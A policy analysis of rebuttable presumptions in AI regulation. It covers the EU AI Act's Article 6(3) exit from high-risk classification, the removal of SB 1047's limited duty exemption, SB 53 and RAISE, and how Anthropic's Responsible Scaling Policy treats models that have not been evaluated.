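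The presumption depends on the system's intended purpose, which the provider sets out in its instructions, sales material and technical documentation. A provider might therefore try to avoid the presumption by describing its product vaguely. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), if a company markets an assistant for every kind of task and does not consistently exclude the high-risk ones, those tasks count as part of the assistant's intended purpose. Excluding recruitment in the terms of service does not help if the company's advertising shows the assistant comparing CVs.

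### The four grounds

A provider can use the exit if its system meets any one of four conditions. The table gives an example of each, based on the draft guidelines and recital 53 of the Act, and a change that would make the system high-risk again.

| Ground | System that could qualify | Change that would disqualify it |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow procedural task | Sorts university applications by the level of study | Ranks the applicants |
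| Improving finished human work | Flags contradictions in an official's completed decision on benefits | Proposes a substantially different decision |
| Detecting patterns in past decisions | Shows where a teacher's grades depart from the teacher's usual pattern | Replaces the grades without proper human review |
| Preparatory task | Finds the legal provisions relevant to a benefits claim | Recommends whether to grant the claim |

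A preparatory task has to come before the assessment, while a narrow procedural task can also happen during it. The ground for detecting patterns leaves the most room for a system to influence a human decision. The system may compare a finished decision with earlier ones, and a person may then change the decision because of the comparison. That person has to look again at the evidence behind the original decision, not just accept the system's flag.

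The ground for improving finished work is harder to apply. The European Commission counts tools that flag errors for quality assurance as improvements, but says an improvement should not change the rights or the legal or economic position of the people affected. If an official reverses a refusal of benefits because the tool found a contradiction, the claimant's position changes. The provider of such a tool would be safer if it could also rely on the ground for detecting patterns, under which a human review may change the result.

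The Commission reads Article 6(3) as requiring no separate assessment of risk. A system that meets one of the conditions may leave the high-risk class even if some risk remains, and a system that meets none has to stay, however safe it is. For example, a company could not remove a ranking tool from the class by showing that it had passed every test for bias. A company rebuts the presumption by describing the system's task, which is much easier than producing evidence about a model's capabilities. The Commission interprets the conditions narrowly because they are exceptions to rules that protect fundamental rights. It can add or modify conditions by delegated act.

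### Why profiling rules out the exit

A system listed in Annex III always stays high-risk if it profiles people, even if it meets one of the four conditions. Profiling means automated processing of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as work performance, health, reliability or behaviour. Grouping people by age or height is not necessarily profiling, but using those facts to predict their behaviour is.

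The profiling rule applies even when the people profiled are not the subjects of the decision. The European Commission gives the example of a tool that looks for deviations from a company's past hiring decisions. The tool could qualify under the ground for detecting patterns, but it remains high-risk because it also evaluates the personal characteristics of the recruiters who conduct the interviews. By contrast, a customs tool that rates a shipment's risk from its route and payment method does not profile anyone, because it assesses goods.

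### The provider judges its own case

| | Systemic-risk presumption | High-risk presumption |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Training compute above 10^25 FLOP | Intended use listed in Annex III |
| What the provider must show | Its model presents no systemic risk | Its system meets one of four conditions and does not profile people |
| Who decides | The Commission | The provider |
| Duties in the meantime | All systemic-risk duties | Documentation and registration only |
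| Outside check | Before the model leaves the class | Afterwards, if an authority has reason to doubt the provider |

Article 6(4) requires the provider to document its assessment before it releases the system. According to the draft guidelines, the document should describe the system's intended purpose and explain why Annex III covers it, which condition applies and why, and why the system does not profile people. The provider must also register the system in a public EU database and give the assessment to any authority that asks for it, but it does not need prior approval to release the system.

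Under Article 80, a market surveillance authority (a national body that checks products already on sale) must evaluate a system if it has sufficient reason to think that the provider wrongly classified it as not high-risk. If the authority confirms this, it orders the provider to comply and can set a deadline. A provider that made an honest mistake risks a fine if it misses the deadline, while one that misclassified the system to avoid the rules can be fined straight away.

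Under the European Union's Digital Omnibus, the AI Office, rather than a national authority, has exclusive power over most systems built on a general-purpose model from the same corporate group, and over systems embedded in very large online platforms or search engines. If OpenAI sold a hiring tool based on its own model, the AI Office would normally check the tool's classification.

The European Commission lets a provider use the exit only if it "can demonstrate" that a condition applies, which suggests that the provider bears the burden of persuasion. If the evidence in an authority's evaluation is evenly balanced, the system should count as high-risk. But this burden matters only once an authority begins to examine the system. Until then the provider's own conclusion stands, so in practice the authority has to find the cases worth checking.

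### Software that sorts job applications

Suppose an employer receives 1,000 applications for five jobs and buys AI software to analyse and filter them. Annex III lists systems intended for this purpose, so the software is high-risk unless its provider can use the Article 6(3) exit.

The simplest version of a recruitment tool files each application under the right vacancy, converts CVs into a standard layout and marks duplicates. It resembles the tool for university applications, and its provider can probably rely on the ground for narrow procedural tasks. The provider of a version that scores each applicant from 1 to 100 cannot rely on that ground, because the score is a value judgement about the applicant. The score is also profiling, since it predicts how well someone would do the job.

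A version that checks for a required driving licence is harder to classify. If an AI model reads the CVs and tags each one that mentions a licence, it extracts a fact and leaves the judgement to the recruiter. If it hides the other 600 applications, the recruiter will never see an applicant who has a licence but forgot to mention it. The Commission's example of a tool for filing visa documents qualifies only if the tool does not filter out or hide any of them. There is therefore a reasonable case that the tagging version is not high-risk, but only a weak one for the version that hides applications. If the same filter were written as a fixed rule, it might not be an AI system, in which case the Act's high-risk rules would not apply.

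McCann FitzGerald's *Employment Spotlight*, a law firm's summary for employers, distinguishes tools that materially influence a decision affecting someone's career from tools with a purely logistical, informational or retrospective function. It concludes that the exit offers employers limited relief.

#### Whether a human decides

It does not help the provider of the scoring tool that a recruiter makes the final choice, because human involvement doesn't change what the system is for. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system* (2026), a law firm blog post, states that there is no exemption for keeping a human in the loop. Angene (2026), in *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI*, warns employers that a tool may be high-risk if it materially influences an employment decision, even if a person makes the final decision.

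Human oversight is one of the duties that come with high-risk status, so it could hardly be a reason to escape that status. The Commission's position also makes practical sense, because a recruiter with 1,000 applications and a ranked list will probably read the top of the list most carefully. The recruiter's formal power to disagree with the ranking then does little for the applicant in 900th place.

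The work people do can still help show that an AI system's task is narrow or preparatory. If recruiters assess every applicant first and the software then corrects the spelling in their written reasons, that order supports an exemption on the ground that the system improves finished human work.

#### Linked systems

A vendor could split the scoring tool into three products: one that extracts skills from CVs into a table, one that compares the table with the job description, and one that invites the best matches to interviews. If the products' joint output materially influences an individual decision, the European Commission treats them as one system and none of them can use the exit, even though the extraction product looks procedural on its own. The same applies to AI agents that coordinate a series of linked actions for a high-risk purpose.

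A function can still leave the high-risk class if it is separable and provides no input to the assessment of individual cases. For example, a calendar tool that books meeting rooms for every interview should qualify, regardless of who chose the candidates.

The rule is harder to apply when the parts come from different companies. A vendor may sell an exempt extraction tool that an employer later connects to a ranking tool. Under Article 25, a company that changes a system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes over the provider's obligations. The employer could therefore become the provider of a high-risk system by linking two products, even if the vendor of one had lawfully registered it as exempt.

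### The status of the guidelines

The Act required the Commission to publish guidelines on high-risk classification by 2 February 2026. According to the National Law Review's *What to Know About the European Commission's Draft Guidelines*, Commission official Renate Nikolay said in January that more time was needed to provide legal certainty. The Commission published a draft on 19 May and consulted companies and other interested parties over the following weeks. The newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded reported in *Draft high-risk guidelines* (2026) that the Commission planned to adopt the final version by the end of the year. As of 4 December 2026, no final version appeared to be public.

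Even the final guidelines will not bind providers or courts, but they will matter to a provider that uses the exit, because Article 80 requires authorities to base their evaluations on them.

### The dispute over registration

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to stop requiring registration of systems that providers had assessed as not high-risk. Its *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) presents this as reducing the burden on providers whose systems perform only narrow or procedural tasks. Providers would still have had to document their assessments.

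The Commission's reasoning assumes that these providers have classified their systems correctly, an assumption that registration helps outsiders check. The Commission did not prepare an impact assessment because it considered the changes technical. It estimated that the whole package would save €297 million to €433 million.

Parliament and the Council did not accept the deletion. Parliament adopted its first amendments to the proposal on 26 March 2026. According to Mondaq, they reached political agreement on the package on 7 May. On 16 June, Parliament replaced its amendments with a position that matched the agreed text (European Parliament, 2026), and the Council approved it on 29 June. Recital 22 of the final regulation describes registration as "crucial for effective market surveillance and public accountability".

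The regulation removes two items from the information a provider must register: a short summary of its reasons for considering the system not high-risk, and the list of member states where the system is available. The provider still has to name the system, describe its intended purpose and state which of the four conditions it relies on.

This saves providers very little work, because they must write down their reasons anyway, and the loss to outsiders is greater. A trade union that looks up a hiring tool will learn that its provider calls the task "preparatory" but not why. A national authority can request the full assessment, but it can no longer tell from the register which systems are on sale in its own country. The entries for police and migration systems are in a non-public section of the database.

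Both versions of the rules also leave a gap in registration, because a provider that concludes Annex III doesn't cover its system has nothing to register. A company with a doubtful case can therefore avoid public notice by disputing that Annex III applies instead of rebutting the presumption that the system is high-risk.

### When the rules apply

The Digital Omnibus also postponed the high-risk rules, mainly because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

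| Type of system | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Products under EU safety law, and their safety components | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The exit in Article 6(3) is available only for systems in the first row. No authority has yet had a chance to overturn a provider's use of it, because the rules it exempts systems from do not apply yet.

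The postponement covers Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's chapter on high-risk systems. The registration duty in Article 49(2) is in Section 5, so on a literal reading it has applied since 2 August 2026. But Article 6 is in Section 1, so the high-risk classification does not apply yet, and a provider can hardly claim an exemption from it. The registration duty therefore probably has no practical effect until December 2027.

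Many existing systems may never need the exit. The high-risk rules apply to systems already on the market before the new date only if their design changes significantly afterwards. A hiring tool launched in November 2027 could stay outside the rules as long as its design doesn't change significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design stays the same.

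### Under-classification and the cost of prior approval

The Commission's 2021 proposal for the Act had no such exit. In September 2023, while lawmakers were negotiating one, more than a hundred civil society organisations, including European Digital Rights, urged them to drop it. They argued that it would let developers decide whether the law applied to them, and that developers would have an interest in deciding it didn't.

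A simple calculation supports the concern. Leaving aside ethics and reputation, misclassifying a system pays if

S > p × F

where S is the saving on compliance, p is the probability that an authority discovers the misclassification and shows that it was deliberate, and F is the fine. The usual cap on fines is the same as for general-purpose models, except that small companies face the lower of its two amounts. For a company with a turnover of €10 million, that is 3% of turnover, or €300,000. If compliance would cost €90,000, the threat of a fine deters it only if p is above 30%. The Digital Omnibus extended the lower cap to somewhat larger companies, known as small mid-caps.

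Misclassification also reduces the chance that anyone will discover it. An employer has to tell applicants when it uses a high-risk system, but this duty doesn't apply if the system is classified as not high-risk. A rejected applicant who doesn't know that software ranked her has no reason to complain to an authority.

Providers may misclassify their systems by accident as often as they do so deliberately. In ITPro's *European Commission opens public consultation on long-awaited draft for high-risk AI guidelines*, Patrick Sullivan of A-LIGN, which sells compliance services, says he expects most providers to misapply Article 6(3). He has a commercial interest in saying so, but an earlier study also found widespread uncertainty about classification. In 2023 the German organisation appliedAI tried to classify 106 business AI systems under the drafts of the Act. It judged 18% to be high-risk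 and 42% not to be, and could not decide on the other 40%. The Commission had expected only 5% to 15% of AI systems to be high-risk. The study predates the final wording of the exit and the draft guidelines, which settle some of the doubtful cases, so the unclear share may now be smaller.

The main argument for self-assessment is that regulators could not approve every exit in advance. The Commission can examine arguments about systemic risk individually because only dozens of models exceed the compute threshold. But Annex III covers ordinary software in schools, banks, personnel departments and public offices. Reviewing 10,000 systems at three working days each would take about 136 years of staff time. Member states were already late in setting up their authorities, and a queue would delay harmless tools that only sort documents.

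Parliament's negotiating position of June 2023 offered an option between prior approval and no notice at all. Providers would have had to send a reasoned notification to a national authority, which would have had three months to object. A regulator would have seen the provider's reasons without having to make a formal decision on every system. The final Act replaced notification with documentation and registration, and the Digital Omnibus has now removed the reasons from the register.

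Authorities could measure how often providers misuse the exit by checking a random sample of registered systems. If they examined 200 and found that 20% should have been classified as high-risk, the true share would probably lie between about 14% and 26%. They would have to request the full assessment for each system, because the register no longer contains a summary.

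## California's limited duty exemption and the fixed thresholds that followed

For about four and a half months of 2024, California's SB 1047 included an exemption from most of its duties for developers of very large models who found their own models free of dangerous capabilities. Article 6(3) of the EU AI Act similarly lets the provider of a hiring tool assess its own system. The version of SB 1047 that legislators passed did not include the exemption, and neither did the state laws that followed.

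### The exemption as drafted

State senator Scott Wiener introduced the bill on 7 February 2024. It covered models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. To include later, more efficient models, early versions also covered any model likely to perform as well as one trained with that much compute in 2024. The developer of a "covered model" had to meet the full set of duties unless it could make what the bill first called a "positive safety determination".

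As introduced, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024) allowed a limited duty exemption if the developer "can reasonably exclude the possibility that a covered model has a hazardous capability". The developer also had to exclude the possibility that the model came close to having one, accounting for a reasonable safety margin and later modification.

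A hazardous capability was the ability to enable one of four kinds of harm, in a way that would be much harder without a covered model:

- a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon that causes mass casualties
- cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that cause at least $500 million of damage
- at least $500 million of damage by a model that acts on its own in ways that would be criminal for a person
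- other threats to public safety of comparable severity

As under the European Commission's guidelines, a developer could not rely on its safeguards to meet this test. It had to allow for modifications including further training, access to new tools or data, and the removal of safeguards. A capability counted even if it appeared only after outside experts fine-tuned the model to bring it out.

The $500 million figures made the test harder to apply. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that supported the bill, wanted them removed because testers could hardly estimate damage in advance. Its comments appear in the Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis for a hearing on 2 April, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024).

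The developer made the determination itself. It then had to send a certificate stating the basis for its decision, under penalty of perjury, to the Frontier Model Division, a new office that the bill would have created in the state's Department of Technology. The division could review the certificate and advise the Attorney General, who could sue, but the developer did not need the division's approval.

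A developer without an exemption could still train its model, but first had to protect the model against theft, build in the ability to shut it down, and adopt a written safety protocol that specified its tests. It could not start training if an unreasonable risk of one of the listed harms remained. After training, it had to run the tests and check again whether the exemption applied. If it still did not, the developer had to put safeguards in place before release, certify its compliance every year, and report safety incidents within 72 hours.

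Under SB 1047, a developer that could not predict a model's abilities could train it under the full duties, test it, and be released from those duties if the results were good enough. Article 52 of the AI Act does not expressly provide for this second check.

### No more capable than a harmless model

A developer could show that its model was weaker than one already considered safe, instead of ruling out each hazardous capability. In the February text, the model had to score lower on all relevant benchmarks than either a model outside the bill's scope that "manifestly lacks hazardous capabilities" or a covered model that already had an exemption.

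By 16 April the model also had to have no greater general capability than the reference model. Without this condition, a developer might have picked a reference model that did well on the standard tests but was weaker at everything else.

Under the rule, an exempt model could serve as the reference for exempting another. Successive exemptions could not extend to increasingly dangerous models, because each model had to score lower on the benchmarks than the one before it.

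This ground mostly spared developers from having to prove a negative, but few could have used it. A developer who pays for more than 10^26 FLOP of training normally expects the model to beat smaller ones. The likely users were developers whose runs had gone badly or whose models were too specialised to do well on general tests. A developer claiming the exemption before training would have had to forecast the scores, as European providers do when they contest a classification early.

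A drafting error in June further weakened the basis for the exemption, which referred to the benchmarks "relevant under subdivision (f)", the bill's definition of a covered model. The 5 June version deleted the benchmarks from that definition but kept the reference, so the exemption no longer specified any benchmarks. The Frontier Model Division had until July 2026 to publish guidance on suitable ones.

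### Honest mistakes and careless ones

The first version made no allowance for honest mistakes. Under the 20 March version, a developer that wrongly claimed an exemption in good faith would count as compliant if it reported the error within 30 days of finishing training and stopped operating the model until it met the ordinary duties.

Suppose a company claims an exemption before training and finishes the run on 30 June. If its own tests in July reveal a hazardous capability, it can report the error by 30 July and owes no penalty. If users discover the capability in October, the clause no longer applies, and the company would have to argue that its exemption was reasonable when it claimed it.

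The bill treated an exemption as unreasonable if the developer reached a wrong result because it had ignored foreseeable risks or foreseeable weaknesses in its tests. A risk was foreseeable if, by the time of release, it had been identified by another developer of a comparable model, the US standards agency NIST, the Frontier Model Division, or a testing organisation that either agency cited. The wording did not require the other developer to have published its finding, so a company might have been held to a discovery it had no way of knowing about.

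Perjury under California's Penal Code normally means stating something one knows to be false, so an honest mistake doesn't usually qualify. However, section 125 treats an unqualified statement of something the speaker doesn't know to be true the same as one the speaker knows to be false. An executive who flatly certified that an untrained model would be harmless would therefore have taken a real risk of perjury, while certifying the company's forecasts and reasoning would have been much less risky.

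The June version capped the civil penalty for a first violation at 10% of the market price of the computing power used in training, and for later violations at 30%. For a training run that used $100 million of computing power, the caps would be $10 million and $30 million.

### Changes from one text to the next

| Text of 2024 | Change |
|---|---|
| 7 February | Every developer of a covered model must check whether it can make a "positive safety determination" |
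| 20 March | Protection for mistakes made in good faith |
| 16 April | New name, "limited duty exemption", and the check before training becomes optional |
| 5 June | "Reasonable assurance" replaces "reasonably exclude the possibility"; training must also cost more than $100 million |
| 20 June | Exemption removed |
| August | "Reasonable care" replaces "reasonable assurance" in the remaining duties |

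"Limited duty exemption" was a more accurate name than "positive safety determination", which sounds like a verdict that a model is safe. The finding only released the developer from some duties. The April text of the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), which introduced the new name, also changed "shall" to "may", so a developer that preferred to comply in full could skip the check before training.

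Wiener invited further amendments on 20 May in *An Open Letter to the AI Community* (2024), published by SafeSecureAI. The Senate passed the bill the next day with the exemption still in it and the original standard unchanged, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Passed Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*.

MultiState's *California Narrows Its Model-Level AI Proposal* reports that on 5 June the California Legislature relaxed the standard to "reasonable assurance", which the bill defined as less than "full certainty or practical certainty". A developer now had to give good grounds for believing that the capability was absent, rather than rule it out entirely, which is very hard to do for a technology whose abilities often surprise its makers.

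The relaxed exemption lasted 15 days. The text of 5 June is the last one that contains it.

### Why the Assembly removed it

*Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for a hearing on 18 June, proposed removing the exemption for two reasons.

One problem was that developers had to assess a model before it existed. The committee quoted the California Chamber of Commerce, which called this a "perpetual catch-22" because a developer could not test a model without training it, and could not train it without first making the exemption determination.

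The Senate Judiciary Committee had already answered the same objection in April. It pointed out that the bill required developers only to determine *whether* they could make the finding. Those that could not were free to train under the ordinary safeguards, and the committee expected most developers to be in that position. The objection was even weaker by June, because the April amendment had made the check before training optional. The Assembly committee's summary also left out the second check, after training, when a developer would have a real model to test. The Assembly committee's first reason therefore describes the bill poorly, although it does show that the exemption was hard to understand.

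The committee's other, more fundamental reason was that the bill rested on the idea that advanced models are "inherently risky above a certain compute threshold", so it made little sense to exempt some of them completely. On this view, compute above the threshold is enough to justify basic precautions, whatever a particular model can do. Removing the exemption thus turned something close to a rebuttable presumption into a fixed threshold.

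Wiener explained the threshold to the Senate committee by saying that nobody could rule out "without testing" that models larger than any yet trained would have hazardous capabilities. This is a reason to test every model above the threshold, but not to keep the duties in place after the tests come out clean. His statement in the Assembly analysis defends the bill in general terms and doesn't mention the exemption.

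Three further explanations for the removal are plausible, but they are inferences, because the committee gave none of them as a reason.

- **Proving a negative.** Industry groups did argue that developers could never rule out hazardous capabilities. Legislators responded to this on 5 June by relaxing the standard, which suggests that they still meant to keep the exemption at that point.
- **Liability for a wrong certificate.** The Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, called the bill's certification requirements "hopelessly unworkable". But removing the exemption did not remove the threat of perjury. The committee's text required every developer of a covered model to certify its compliance each year, also under penalty of perjury.
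- **A narrower class of models.** The $100 million cost test had entered the bill two weeks earlier. At the price that Heim and Koessler estimated, about $70 million for 10^26 FLOP, a run would have had to reach about 1.4 × 10^26 to meet it. If computing prices halved, the figure would rise to about 2.9 × 10^26. Fewer developers would have needed an exit, especially small ones.

The last explanation best fits the committee's thinking. In its analysis, the committee stresses that the bill affected only models costing more than $100 million and that the bill's requirements were "not onerous", but it never connects these points to the exemption.

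The committee also saw that models above 10^26 FLOP might one day prove harmless, so it let the Frontier Model Division adjust the compute threshold starting in 2027. This could remove a whole class of models from the law's coverage at once. The division could not change the cost test. An adjustable threshold works well when models fall behind the frontier together, but it doesn't help the developer of one unusually weak model.

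#### What the change cost and gained

The LessWrong post *Thoughts on SB 1047* criticizes the removal of the limited duty exemption, arguing that it made the bill more costly without making anyone safer. This is right about models that are in fact harmless, because writing protocols for them prevents no damage.

The argument depends, however, on developers claiming the exemption only when their models qualified. They would have judged their own models without prior approval, and each wrong exemption would have released a dangerous model from nearly all the duties. The Future of Life Institute had objected in April to large companies "grading their own homework" and asked for independent audits. The Assembly committee made audits compulsory from 2028, but only for developers still subject to the duties. The committee could instead have kept the exemption and required an auditor to confirm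 each claim, which would have addressed the concern about self-assessment with less burden on developers of weak models.

Removing the exemption also affected open-source developers. SafeSecureAI's *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?*, a campaign page for the bill, said they could release any covered model openly if tests reasonably showed that it had no highly hazardous capabilities. Without the exemption, a developer could still release a model after a clean test result, but had to meet the protocol and certification requirements and remained responsible for the model.

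Developers of specialised models lost the most when the limited duty exemption ended, because SB 1047, unlike the AI Act, was not restricted to general-purpose models. A weather model trained with 2 × 10^26 FLOP at a cost of $140 million would have been a covered model. Its developer could easily have given reasonable assurance that the model would not help anyone build a weapon, but after 20 June would have owed the same duties as the maker of a leading chatbot.

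### Reasonable care and the veto

For two months after the exemption was removed, the bill still required a developer's safety protocol to provide "reasonable assurance" that its models would not pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm, the bill's term for the listed disasters. In August legislators replaced this requirement with a duty to take reasonable care to avoid such risks.

Reasonable assurance concerns the result, so a developer must have good grounds for believing that its model is acceptably safe. Reasonable care, which American courts have long applied to drivers, doctors and manufacturers, concerns conduct and requires more precautions when the danger is greater. The developer of a weak model could therefore have met this standard with fewer precautions than the developer of a powerful one, which restored a little of the relief the exemption had offered. The audit and annual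 paperwork requirements were not similarly reduced for weaker models.

Legislators also softened enforcement. According to the Future of Life Institute's *SB 1047 Media Advisory* (2024), the August version contained no criminal violations, and developers faced civil penalties only after actual harm or an imminent threat to public safety. A court could still order a developer to fix a serious vulnerability before any harm occurred.

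Governor Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024 (Tech Policy Press, *California Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, 2024). In his veto message, he criticised the bill for regulating models by size. He argued that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous and that the bill would apply strict standards even to the basic functions of a large system.

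The limited duty exemption could have freed a large, harmless model from the bill's duties, but not a capable model that a company used for harmless purposes, because the test was based on what the model could do. It also would have done nothing about dangerous models below the threshold.

### SB 53, RAISE and SB 315

After the veto, Newsom convened experts to propose a framework for frontier models, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025). Wiener's next bill, SB 53, became law in September 2025. It keeps the 10^26 FLOP threshold but imposes much lighter duties, and it adds a second threshold based on revenue.

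Any developer of a model above the compute threshold must publish a transparency report when it releases the model and must report critical safety incidents to the state. Only a "large frontier developer", with yearly revenue above $500 million including that of its affiliates, must also publish a safety framework, follow it, and summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk. The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million per violation from these large developers.

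Under SB 53, a developer cannot escape these duties by showing that its model is harmless. It can only argue that it falls outside the law's definitions because its compute was below 10^26 FLOP, its revenue was below $500 million, or its product is not a foundation model, which the law defines as a model trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks. That last requirement excludes the weather model, which the final SB 1047 would have covered with no way to become exempt.

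SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those a developer made in good faith and that were reasonable in the circumstances. Only new legislation can change the law's thresholds. From 2027 the Department of Technology must recommend updates each year, but it can't adopt them or exempt an individual model.

New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, takes effect in January 2027. The version the legislature passed that June applied to developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing power for frontier models, and it banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It exempted universities engaged in academic research, regardless of what their models could do. Later amendments brought the law close to SB 53, with the same thresholds of 10^26 FLOP and $500 million in revenue.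 RAISE also has no procedure for contesting whether a particular model is dangerous. Illinois used fixed thresholds as well in SB 315 (2026).

### What a weak model costs its developer

Suppose a company with yearly revenue of $200 million trains a general-purpose model with 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP, which costs about $105 million at Heim and Koessler's price. The model performs no better than much smaller models that are clearly harmless. The table shows what each set of rules would require of the company if all of them applied.

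| Rules | Duties for the weak model | Way out |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, text of 5 June 2024 | Security, shutdown ability and a safety protocol during training; tests afterwards | The company's own finding, before or after training |
| SB 1047 as passed | The same, plus safeguards, outside audits and yearly compliance statements | None |
| SB 53 | Transparency report and incident reports | None |
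| EU AI Act | All systemic-risk obligations | The Commission accepts the company's arguments |

Under the June version of SB 1047, the company would have paid for precautions during training and one round of tests, and then almost nothing. Under the version the legislature passed, the costs would have continued for as long as the model was in use. SB 53 has no such exemption, but its requirements for this company are so light that an exemption would hardly be worth the legal fees. The EU imposes heavy duties and allows companies to rebut the presumption, so a rebuttal is worth the most there.

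But if the company's revenue is $2 billion, SB 53 requires it to publish a safety framework and assess catastrophic risks, however weak its model is. If it also makes stronger models, the weak one adds little work, since one framework can cover them all. The burden is heaviest for a large firm, such as a bank or a carmaker, whose only frontier model is a failure. The revenue of the whole group counts, including revenue unrelated to AI.

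The revenue threshold therefore serves part of the old exemption's purpose, but it depends on the developer's size rather than the model's danger. A well-funded laboratory with no product yet, and so no revenue, could train the most capable model in the country without owing a safety framework under SB 53. The limited duty exemption would not have exempted that model unless the laboratory misjudged it. SB 53 leaves this gap in exchange for a rule that is easy to apply and nearly impossible to dispute, a tradeoff that is easier to defend while the duties consist mainly of publishing and reporting.

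A particular model's danger still matters under SB 53, but at a later stage. A large developer's framework must explain how it sets and assesses the thresholds at which a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk. The developer can release a model without special safeguards if its own tests place the model below those thresholds. This finding is much like the one SB 1047 would have asked the developer to certify, except that under SB 53 the developer chooses the thresholds.

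## Treating an unevaluated model as if it had reached a higher tier

SB 53 does not specify what a developer must assume about a model if the developer hasn't run its tests or can't interpret the results. In some safety frameworks, the developer promises to treat such a model as having crossed the threshold unless it can show otherwise. This promise is a rebuttable presumption that the developer imposes on itself, and the developer also decides whether it has been rebutted.

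The developer first defines a threshold, such as the ability to help a person with basic scientific training make a known biological weapon. Before release, it has to show that the model is below that threshold. If it succeeds, it keeps its ordinary safeguards in place; otherwise it applies stronger ones, even though nobody has shown that the model is dangerous.

Suppose a developer decides that a model needs stronger safeguards if it can complete at least half of a set of laboratory tasks. The model completes 12 of 30, or 40%. By the formula used earlier for test scores, the margin of error is about 17.5 points, so the true rate could be as high as 57.5%. A developer that treats the model as higher-tier by default must apply the stronger safeguards because it can't rule out a rate of 50%, while one that acts only on a positive finding can keep its ordinary safeguards because its best estimate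 is below 50%.

More testing could settle this doubt. With 93 tasks and the same score, the margin would fall just below ten points and the showing would succeed. But more tasks would not reveal whether the testers had elicited the model's full capability. If better prompts would have raised the score by ten points, the larger test would give a precise but wrong answer. A developer that has run no tests is in the same position as one with unclear results, since neither can show that its model is below the threshold.

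### Anthropic's default and its replacement

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, wrote the clearest default into its *Responsible Scaling Policy*. In October 2024, according to the changelog in version 3.4, it replaced a fixed list of tests with a duty to make "an affirmative case" that each model was far enough from the capability thresholds. If the company could not make that case, it had to act as though the model had passed the threshold.

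Under version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from May 2025, a model treated as if it had reached the higher tier had to have AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) safeguards. Anthropic then had to run another assessment to confirm that the model did not need still stronger ones. If it couldn't put the ASL-3 safeguards in place immediately, it promised to reduce the interim risk to "acceptable levels", which is less demanding than the AI Act's rule that all obligations apply while the Commission decides. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 as a precaution in May 2025.

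How strictly a company applies such a clause depends on what it accepts as a showing. In an October 2024 entry on its policy page, Anthropic (2026) reviewed its first year under the policy and reported that it had finished one round of evaluations three days late. Some tests had also lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, such as letting it reason step by step. The company judged the risk to be minimal and extended the permitted interval between evaluations from three months to six. It did not mention temporarily upgrading its safeguards. The affirmative-case rule took effect only with the policy revision that extended the interval, so Anthropic didn't break it, but under a strict reading either lapse would have counted as a failed showing.

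In February 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold for models that can fully automate entry-level AI research. The company acknowledged that "confidently ruling out this threshold is becoming increasingly difficult" and relied on assessments that were more subjective than it would like. It had already promised to write sabotage risk reports for all future models clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, whether or not they crossed the threshold. This was a sensible precaution because the reports provided much of the analysis that crossing it would have required. But the company still accepted a subjective judgement as enough to show that the model was below the threshold, and the default did not specify how confident the company had to be.

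#### Version 3

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced version 3.0, a complete rewrite of what it called its voluntary framework. The company explains the change in version 3.1 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), arguing that if one developer paused to add safeguards while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the world might be less safe. Anthropic also considered it too early to specify which evaluations would show that a model had passed a threshold.

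The new policy still says developers must argue that their models are safe, but the duty to make a "strong argument" is now mostly a recommendation for the whole industry, and Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit" to following these recommendations unilaterally. Anthropic has also changed the wording of the trigger for its own models. It now considers the threshold for automated research met "if we determine" that its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or that AI progress has doubled in speed for reasons that plausibly include automation. Without such a finding, the threshold has no effect, so doubt about the model now favours release.

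Anthropic still commits to delaying development, if necessary, when it has a "highly capable" model, meaning one past the automated-research threshold, and "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon have such a model. In that case it will require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and will wait until it has that argument or no longer believes it has a significant lead. It makes a similar promise to match competitors that have strong safety measures. Both promises depend on facts about other companies that Anthropic acknowledges it will often be unable to establish. Under version 3, uncertainty about competitors therefore releases Anthropic from having to make the argument, whereas uncertainty about a model triggered stronger safeguards under the earlier policy.

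Version 3 is stricter than the old policy in some respects. Anthropic promises to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections against known chemical and biological weapons, so the precaution it took with Opus 4 no longer depends on any test. It must also publish a Risk Report every three to six months explaining whether it believes it has crossed the thresholds and how much risk remains. If a decision to proceed rests largely on the argument that competitors pose similar risks, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that oversees the company, must approve the report.

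Anthropic issued four more versions by July 2026, and three of them changed a capability threshold. Under the July version, Anthropic will not count the threshold for automated research as crossed if AI tools speed up research dramatically but other factors slow it down enough that overall progress stays constant. The company concedes that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

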